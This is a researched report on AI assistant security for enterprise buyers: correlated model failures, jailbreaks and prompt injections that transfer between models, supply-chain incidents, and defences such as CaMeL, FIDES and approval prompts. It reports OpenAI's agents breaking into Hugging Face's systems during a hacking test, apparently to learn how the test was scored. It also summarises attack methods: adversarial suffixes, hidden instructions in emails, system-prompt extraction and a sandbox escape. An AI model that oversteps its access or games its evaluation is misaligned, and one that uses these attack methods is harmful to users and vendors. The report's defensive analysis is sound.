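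Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can both end up worse off by using the same hiring algorithm, under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second on that list. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

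Software vendors could face a similar problem. Each might sensibly choose the safest model available, but if they all choose the same one, they create a single point of failure. The proof does not carry over to security, though, because it depends on two firms competing for the same person, whereas one email product's use of a model takes nothing away from another's. The main danger for software is a sudden shared failure, which Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left out. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether the same holds in other models of monoculture.

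Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They compared how often every system failed a person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure by every system ÷ expected rate if independent

If two products each fail against 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, both would fail against 0.25% of attacks. If they always fail together, both would fail against 5%, which is 20 times the rate expected from independent failures.

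The researchers first trained simple programs on German credit records and American census data to make predictions about people, such as whether someone had a job. Programs trained on the same examples were generally more likely to fail the same people than programs trained on different examples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical overall error rates, so testing each program separately would not have revealed the difference.

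Sharing a model gave mixed results. In tests on photographs, programs built on a shared model, CLIP, failed together less often than programs trained from scratch. In tests on text, failures coincided most when developers left the shared model's weights unchanged and trained only a small final layer, and less when they retrained all the weights. If large language models behave similarly, vendors that use a closed model as supplied should have more failures in common than vendors that train a base model much further, as Cursor did with Kimi. However, the tests used small classifiers, which sort text or images into categories, and did not include attacks.

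### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies protects against shared failures only if the models have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

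| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and about 8 points more often if they had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

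The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people often choose the same ones too. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers some support for the trend among accurate models. It also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that allows for their accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the effect, and a different internal design may not be enough to prevent it.

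Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Each pair of models had errors with a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would distort the result. A surprising event also makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, so even unrelated models would show some correlation.

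Using one model to check another is a common safeguard, but it works less well when both models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A vendor that uses a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it would expect from the two models' separate scores.

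The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly picked language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so these rejections may not all be errors.

These studies measure wrong answers rather than security failures. Two models could make the same mistakes on a history exam and still differ in whether they follow an instruction hidden in an email. Finding out whether they share a security flaw requires trying the same attacks on both.

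### Attacks that transfer between models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence of transfer. The researchers used small open-weight models, whose weights let a program calculate which changes to a prompt would help an attack. The program repeatedly replaced parts of a string of characters at the end of a harmful request until the models were likely to begin their answer by agreeing. The researchers then added the finished strings to 388 new harmful requests and sent them to closed models.

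Without any added string, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 answered 8.0%. With added strings, at least one worked for 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. The best single string against GPT-3.5 worked 47.4% of the time.

Later work found such attacks much less universal. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried similar strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Much depended on the safety training. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to break, even with strings developed directly on them. Models trained only on examples of good behaviour refused plain harmful requests, but the strings broke them easily.

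Research on AI agents has since moved from attacks that use strings of characters to attacks in ordinary language. In the 2025 competition described earlier, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

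The most detailed evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against 15 models. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. A web-agent benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), measured transfer as the share of tasks hijacked on one model that were also hijacked on another. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on a small Qwen model and tested them unchanged on other models.

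| Study | Model on which the attacks first worked | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* | GPT-5 | 82.5% on average |
| Same study | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% on average |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Same study | Qwen3 VL | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |
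| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41.2% on Llama 3.1 8B |

In the first two studies, attacks that broke a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones, but many attacks on weaker models failed against stronger ones. An attacker who wants to reach many products therefore has reason to start with the most resistant model, which is harder to break, because each successful attack is likely to work on more products. A vendor with a weak model is also at risk when attackers are targeting a competitor's better-defended one.

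*JailBound* is a partial exception, because attacks developed on a small Qwen model worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a fifth of the time. It tested jailbreaks, whereas the other two studies tested prompt injection. The closed models it attacked were more than a year old when it appeared, so its success rates may not apply to current models.

The high transfer rates from Claude Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next, which would favour attacks that transfer. But some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally broken, so an attack's failure on a different model doesn't always mean that model has better defences.

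Some attacks exploit a weakness that several models share. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. By contrast, the researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models they tested.

### Incidents involving shared software

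The clearest examples of one compromise reaching many organisations did not involve a flaw in a model. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, could connect to customers' databases at Salesforce, a large supplier of sales software. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data from those databases. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft said the attackers had got into its GitHub account months earlier and later taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

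The attackers had genuine tokens, so they didn't need to trick the chatbot or guess a password. A safer model would not have protected the data of Drift's customers. A built-in assistant's connector can be dangerous even when the model works properly, because anyone who holds the connector's access token may be able to reach the same data.

In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions of the LiteLLM library on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python libraries. The added code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers got in through a compromised security scanner that the project used when building its software. There appears to be no reliable public count of the organisations that installed the tampered versions.

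Because the LiteLLM gateway can call many companies' models, a vendor may keep the keys for all its model providers in the same place. Using a second provider protects the vendor if the first has an outage, but not if someone tampers with the gateway and can read both keys.

Hugging Face is another shared part, because many vendors download open-weight models from it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. There appears to be no public evidence that they altered any hosted model, but if they had replaced the weights of a popular one, vendors could have downloaded the altered file and built it into their products.

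The damage an altered model could do depends on how many other models descend from it. In the Hugging Face data that Ma and colleagues collected, 90.1% of 109,211 models traced back to 161 base models. A flaw introduced into an early base model could therefore spread widely, but only to descendants that developers made or updated after the change, because existing copies would stay the same. Direct use was much less concentrated. Of the 2,975 models that applications named, 2,059 appeared in only one application, and the most popular appeared in 64.

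Ordinary libraries are also widely shared. Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the 3,859 applications depended on libraries with known vulnerabilities. The developers of about 70% of those applications had not installed updates that could have reduced the risk. Not every such vulnerability is exploitable, since an application may never use the faulty part of a library. The applications were public projects, many of them little used, and commercial vendors may be more careful.

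### What limits the spread

Two products that use the same model can respond differently to the same attack because each has its own system prompt, filters, retrieval and permissions. For example, an instruction to forward a user's emails will fail in an assistant that can only summarise messages, even if the model generates a command to forward them. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that security failures in products built on language models can arise from interactions between the user interface, the search index, the model and the program that uses its output.

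The competition results suggest that differences between products can limit how far a flaw spreads. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, although the weights were the same in all of them. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% on coding agents. The most effective techniques also mostly differed between settings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios, so differences between products offer little protection if the model is weak enough.

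Sharing a model can also make repairs faster. A provider that improves a hosted model or adds a filter can protect every product that uses it on the same day, without waiting for hundreds of vendors to update their software. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A vendor whose product always used Google's latest model would have gained that improvement without writing any code, unlike one whose product was set to keep using the older version.

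A central fix also shortened the Drift attack, but a fix like this cannot recover data that attackers have already copied. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the Drift tokens on 20 August 2025, which ended the attackers' access through them at every customer. By then the attackers had been copying data for more than a week.

Repairs spread more slowly through parts that each vendor installs for itself. Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, and a corrected library helps only the vendors that install it. Some patches also fail to fix the flaw, which led to 34 recurring vulnerabilities in the projects that Wang and colleagues studied. So the same flaw could disappear quickly from products that call a hosted model but last for years in products whose vendors run their own copies.

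There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a flaw in a language model itself causing breaches across many products or customers at once. The transfer studies show that one attack can work on several models in a test, and the Drift incident shows that one stolen set of credentials can expose hundreds of organisations, but neither shows that a model-level attack has done so. Such an attack might be hard to recognise, because each customer would see only its own leak and the victims might have no reason to suspect that their different products shared a model.

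## Limiting the damage from a model that cannot be inspected

A customer who can't examine a model's training or filters has to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The software around the model can still limit the damage. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, gives the rule of thumb that anything an assistant can do at a user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of a prompt injection. For example, an attacker can't make an assistant delete mail if the software gives it no way to do so.

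Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and other organisations, doubt that a general-purpose assistant built on current models can give reliable security guarantees. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they propose that once a model has read untrusted text, the software should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

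### What each measure blocks

| Measure | Step it blocks | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower data permissions | Reading private data | Mostly the customer, through file permissions and the choice of connected services |
| Separation of untrusted text | Letting a document choose the next action | Only the vendor |
| Restricted outbound connections | Sending data out | The vendor on its own servers; the customer on its own network |
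| Human approval | Carrying out a consequential action | The vendor builds it; the customer can sometimes require it |
| Logging | None, but it helps to end an attack sooner and show what it reached | The vendor records; the customer reads what it receives |
| Off switch | Every later step | The vendor builds it; the customer uses it |

Narrowing the assistant's permissions is the customer's most dependable measure, because it works the same way whichever model the product uses. However, the assistant can no longer answer questions about the files it has lost access to. If it has exactly the same access as the employee, as Copilot does, the employee loses access to those files too.

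The customer has much less control over outbound connections. In EchoLeak and the second ReLeak attack, Microsoft's servers sent the data on to the attacker's server, so a firewall in the customer's office would not have detected the transfer.

A log is most useful if it records which messages the product retrieved and which tools the model called. A record of only the prompt and the reply would show nothing wrong if the leak took place in a tool call.

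### A mail assistant before and after two restrictions

For example, a mail assistant might be able to search an employee's whole mailbox and shared files, draft replies for the employee to send, and display pictures from any website. The mailbox holds 40,000 messages, 20 of them unread, and one of the unread messages is from an attacker and contains hidden instructions. When the employee asks for a summary of the unread mail, the model follows those instructions, searches the mailbox for a password and leaks it through a picture's address, as described earlier.

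The vendor now stops the product from loading pictures or anything else from an address that the model has written. When a user asks about unread mail, the software gives the model those 20 messages and no way to search for more.

| Attack | No restrictions | No outside pictures | No outside pictures, and unread mail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an old password out in a picture's address | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
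| Hide an old password in a draft that the employee then sends | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Hide text from another unread message in such a draft | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Give the employee false information | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Leave a message out of the summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first restriction blocks one way for data to leave, and the second cuts the number of messages an attacker can reach from 40,000 to 20. The drafts remain a risk because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, a model can encode data in characters that don't appear on the screen. The vendor could use ordinary software to strip these characters from every draft.

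The last two attacks send no data out of the company, so limiting outbound connections will not stop them. The attacker might write that a supplier has changed its bank account, and include hidden instructions that make the summary add that the finance department has confirmed the change. If the employee pays, the money goes to the attacker. The best protection is the long-standing practice of confirming new bank details by calling a number already on file.

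The vendor can limit such falsehoods by having the model summarise each message in a separate call, so that the attacker's text never appears beside anyone else's. Ordinary software then lists the 20 summaries with their senders. The attacker can still falsify one summary but can't alter or remove the other 19. However, the assistant can no longer detect that three people are asking about the same deadline.

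### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Summarising messages separately is a form of what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern, one of six designs they describe.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of a planned message, or sometimes its recipient |
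| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; a second, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any outside data | Change the data that the program handles |
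| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, which the prompt still selects |

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It combines the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, with a much older security technique that tracks where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later project based on CaMeL, describes the original in detail:

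1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools and can't send instructions back to the planner.
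4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

In the simpler dual-model design, an attacker can't change the plan but can still change the data that passes through it. Step 5 addresses this weakness. For example, if the plan is to email a document to an address found in a message, an attacker might supply the address. CaMeL can block the email because the labels show that the recipient is not allowed to read the document.

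This structure would also help against some of the backdoors described earlier. A trigger consisting of a rare string in a stranger's email would reach only the model without tools. But a trigger that occurs naturally in the employee's own request, such as a type of file path, would still reach the planner, leaving only the policy checks to block any harmful actions.

Only the vendor can build such a system, but a vendor that rents a closed model could do so without the model's weights. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for business use, points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box and adds its controls outside the model.

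### Security gained and usefulness lost

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences with an automated attacker that improved its injections over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each attempt had worked. The assistants did tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel. Like CaMeL, three of the other defences restrict actions. Progent limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request. DRIFT does much the same but also uses a model to check whether any text conflicts with the request. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can be traced to the user.

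| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeding | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

The completion figures come from runs without an attack, so they show what honest users would lose. CaMeL kept attack success at or below 1.8% on all five models in the main comparison, but it completed far fewer tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered completion from 70.2% to 40.4% while reducing attack success only from 1.8% to 0.5%. That gain in security is too small to justify the lost completion when a model already resists this attacker. The case for CaMeL is stronger against better attackers, such as the one that succeeded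 in more than half its attempts in Gray Swan's coding tests, because its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

Progent did badly on a second set of more open-ended tasks, involving shopping, code repositories and daily life, although it looks like the best compromise in the table. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks with no defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE and DRIFT, so other teams should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

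*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, predicts that the loss of function will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The AutoDojo results only partly support this. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.4-mini's task completion rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 40 for the older GPT-4o-mini. But it lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's rate by 51 points, although that model completed the most tasks without a defence.

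A customer can also reduce its risk by telling staff to specify the whole task in their requests, for example by writing "add Tuesday's meeting to my calendar" instead of "deal with this email". Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79.2% of the time when the user told the assistant to follow whatever instructions were in a document or web page, and 32.3% when the user had specified the whole task.

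### Successors and commercial use

Later versions of CaMeL are designed to cover more kinds of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. These assistants' plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches, because the planner has to prepare for screens it hasn't seen. About half of each plan is fallback steps that don't run in a given run of the task. An attacker can't add a step but can make the assistant take the wrong branch by showing it something false. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to check a plan before it runs.

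Forged data is a wider problem for these designs. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that the strongest defences stopped nearly all injected instructions, but attacks using false data disguised as trustworthy succeeded up to 50% of the time.

Microsoft has put a related design, called FIDES, into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building their own assistants. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has experimental support for this kind of labelling. Neither of Microsoft's two articles announces the same protection for Microsoft 365 Copilot, so office customers can't assume they have it.

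FIDES labels data by how far the system trusts it and who may read it. In an example from *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to answer his mail. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. After reading both messages, the assistant can send a reply automatically only to people who were allowed to read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

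Marco isn't in the result, so the software stops the reply or asks Alex first. This works even if there is no attack and the model is merely being too helpful.

FIDES depends on correct labels. If the developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public. It also treats everything after an untrusted message as untrusted, unless the developer hides the message from the main model or removes it. A mail assistant reads untrusted messages all day, so strict settings could produce many requests for approval.

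### Whether approval works

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more worrying because, according to Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with a classifier, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands.

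In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study, 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do, with some reports involving both.

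Better approval prompts help limit the damage. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an assistant's requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. In one example, the user had allowed the assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the assistant asked to send the auditor a file, report.csv. The recipient and tool were both permitted, but the file contained the original invoice rows.

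| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

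Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from rearranging those facts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and their job was easier than most employees' because they made only 12 decisions each, after two practice rounds, and half of the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones will probably do worse.

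Approval works best when it is rare and reserved for actions such as paying an invoice or sending a file outside the company. Asking people to approve a whole plan may also get more of their attention, since Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But a plan doesn't show what an attacker might later insert into a message. A refusal also has to block every way of reaching the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means if the agent can find another way.

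### An acceptance test for customers

A customer can test these limits without seeing the model. Under Microsoft's rule, if the assistant will do something harmful when an ordinary user asks, the customer should assume that an attacker could make it do the same. The tester therefore doesn't need to be good at writing attacks.

1. **Prepare a test account.** Fill it with invented messages and files, and put a different marker word in each place, including one file that the account should not be able to open. Set up a web server that records every request it receives.
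2. **Ask for harmful actions directly.** Ask the assistant to open the forbidden file, display a picture from the test server with a marker in its address, email a marker to an outside account, delete a message and run code that contacts the server. If a marker reaches the server or the outside account without approval, the product fails. A polite refusal from the model isn't a pass, because different wording might succeed. The customer should ask the vendor what would stop the action if the model agreed to it.
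3. **Plant an instruction.** From an outside account, send a message that tells the assistant to add a harmless word to its summary. Try it with both precise and vague requests, many times.
4. **Check the approval prompt.** It should show the recipient, the full text and any attachment. Deny the request, then see whether the assistant gets the same result another way.
5. **Read the log.** Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the test plan to work out from the log what the assistant read and did.
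6. **Turn the feature off.** Repeat the second step and leave the server recording for an hour, since one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out up to eight minutes after the conversation had ended.

The third step gives only a rough measure of the model's resistance. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 attempts. A skilled attacker would also succeed more often than these simple messages do, just as adapted attacks beat guardrails that had stopped fixed attacks.

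The second step has gaps too, and would probably have missed EchoLeak's indirect route through Teams. The test can reveal obvious ways for an assistant to leak data, but an assistant that passes may still have less obvious ones.

A customer should run the whole test before switching the assistant on and again whenever the vendor announces a new model, tool or connected service. The second step is easy to automate, so it could run every week to catch unannounced changes.

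Changes to default settings are another reason to repeat it. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with its classifier as the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans, though Hyrax reports that Enterprise customers still have to choose the classifier. Anthropic's figures suggest that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. But a company on a Team plan that had told its auditors a person approves every command would need to change either the setting or the statement.

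## What vendors disclose, by law and by contract

Customers can retest an assistant after each change only if they know about the changes. They also need to know which model the product uses, so they can tell whether a newly published flaw affects it. Laws, standards and contracts require companies to disclose some of this information, but much of it goes only to the software vendor or to a regulator.

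### What a model bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in other countries, sets out 17 data fields for such a list. Eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The other nine fields describe the list itself, including who wrote it and when.

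A model bill of materials adds the models and the data behind them. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance with 50 items under seven headings: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures, and measurements of security and performance. A model's entry should include its known limitations and any base model it was built on. The group considered adding the system's degree of autonomy, which would help show how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

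Vendors can write these lists in two common machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX covers machine learning models and became a formal standard in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* describes Qwen-7B as an example. It names Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier, and gives a version code that identifies one exact set of files. A "pedigree" entry lists the models that a model was built from. Kimi K2.5 would belong in that entry for Composer 2.

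The OWASP CycloneDX project planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected formal approval in December. The new version can record an AI agent's permissions separately from its observed behavior. It can also record conflicting claims about whether a flaw affects a product, with the author and evidence for each.

SPDX has fields for a model's training and limitations, but ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists them as optional. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only two statements about each model's licence. A minimal example from SPDX gives a model's energy use and a test score, but no base model or training data. A file can therefore meet the format's rules without including anything about the model's origin, so a customer should ask for particular fields. The format is still changing, and Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) describes a test release with updated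 sections on AI and datasets.

### A specimen with gaps

Suppose a vendor called Northmere sells a mail assistant. It rents a closed model, Halden 4, to write the replies, and runs a small open-weight model, Fenn 2, on its own servers to search the mailbox. Part of the assistant's bill of materials might look like this.

| Field | Halden 4 | Fenn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Halden AI | Fenn Labs |
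| Version | "halden-4-latest"; exact version unknown | 2.1, with a code for the exact files |
| Hash of the weights | Unknown | A value that Northmere calculated from the file |
| Base model | Unknown | Corran 7B |
| Training data | "Public web pages and licensed text" | Unknown |
| Licence | Commercial contract | Apache 2.0 |
| Data flow | Mail goes to a cloud host in Ireland | Mail stays on Northmere's servers |
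| Security controls | Northmere's output filter; Halden's filters unknown | Northmere's access controls |
| Security tests | 4 successful injections in 1,000 attempts | None |

Northmere can't supply the missing details about Halden 4 without Halden's help. It has no copy of the weights to fingerprint, and Halden can change which model is behind the label Northmere sends requests to. Fenn 2 is easier to describe because its weights are open, but they don't reveal the training data.

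CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on the list. This works for ordinary libraries but not for Halden 4, because a flaw reported in another model might also affect Halden's undisclosed base model.

CISA also tells the list's author to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. If Halden refuses to name its base model, Northmere has to write "unknown", because Northmere isn't the one withholding the name. The customer then can't tell whether Halden refused to answer or Northmere never asked. Requiring a third entry, such as "requested on 3 March and refused", would be more useful.

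The list can also become outdated without anyone noticing. CISA expects a new list with each software version, but accepts that cloud software changes so often that frequent lists could overwhelm both sides. Halden can change its model between Northmere's releases, and the "halden-4-latest" entry would stay the same. A digital signature on the list proves who wrote it, but not that the contents are correct.

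### How flaws in hosted assistants become public

The CVE catalogue's record of a flaw in an installed program normally lists the versions customers should replace. Customers of a hosted assistant have nothing to install, so cloud companies used to see little point in issuing a record. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE identifiers for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, says that any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets its criteria, however minor, should receive an identifier.

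Large vendors can issue vulnerability identifiers for their own products, so they also decide many borderline cases. OpenAI (2025) assigns them to technical flaws in its products that outsiders report. Its policy doesn't cover flaws its own security staff find in their normal work, so customers may never hear of those.

STAR Labs' *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge)* (2026) reproduces the details of CVE-2026-47644, a flaw in the Copilot built into Microsoft's browser. An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network to obtain confidential information, without an account or any action by the victim. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and Microsoft rates it critical. The record lists an official fix and no known exploitation. A security team can use these details to judge how serious the flaw was, but not to tell whether anyone took its own organisation's data.

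A customer can check a little of this afterwards. It can repeat a published attack on a test account, although a failed attempt may only mean that a filter now blocks that wording. It can also search its logs, if they record retrievals and tool calls and go back far enough. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, so a customer that kept six months of logs would have lost the first two by then. Security software on employees' computers may also miss an attack. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the Reprompt attack got past such software and continued after the user had closed the chat.

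The customer has to ask the vendor when a flaw first appeared, when the fix reached the customer's account, and whether anyone searched the vendor's logs for earlier abuse.

### Whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

In January 2026 the security researcher John Russell said that Microsoft had rejected his four reports about Copilot. They included ways to reveal its system prompt, get around its limits on file uploads, and run commands in its sandbox. According to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft replied that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Russell answered that Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour, because Claude had refused the same inputs.

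TecnetOne, a company blog, makes the opposing argument that models' inability to reliably separate instructions from data is a known limitation of the technology. It adds that OWASP doesn't consider a leaked system prompt a vulnerability in itself, though a leak is dangerous if the prompt contains secrets.

Claude's refusals suggest that Microsoft could have made these attacks harder, but a model that refuses one wording may accept another. A more useful test is whether the attacker gained access to something the product was supposed to protect. A user who reads the system prompt usually hasn't gained such access. EchoLeak gave a stranger access to an employee's private files, and Microsoft accepted it as a vulnerability. The test also excludes most jailbreaks, in which users misuse their own access and other people suffer the harm.

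But an attacker can combine an accepted limitation with a conventional flaw, as ChatMate did when it ran code in Copilot's sandbox and then escaped from it. Customers therefore have reason to want a record of both. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that no one will ever fully prevent jailbreaks, so organisations need a standard severity scale to decide which to deal with first.

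Prompt injection has its own category in the standard list of software weaknesses. In late 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* showed 29 vulnerability records that cited it, which is probably an undercount. The Copilot Chat record, for example, uses the general wording for "injection", so a search for the prompt-injection category could miss it.

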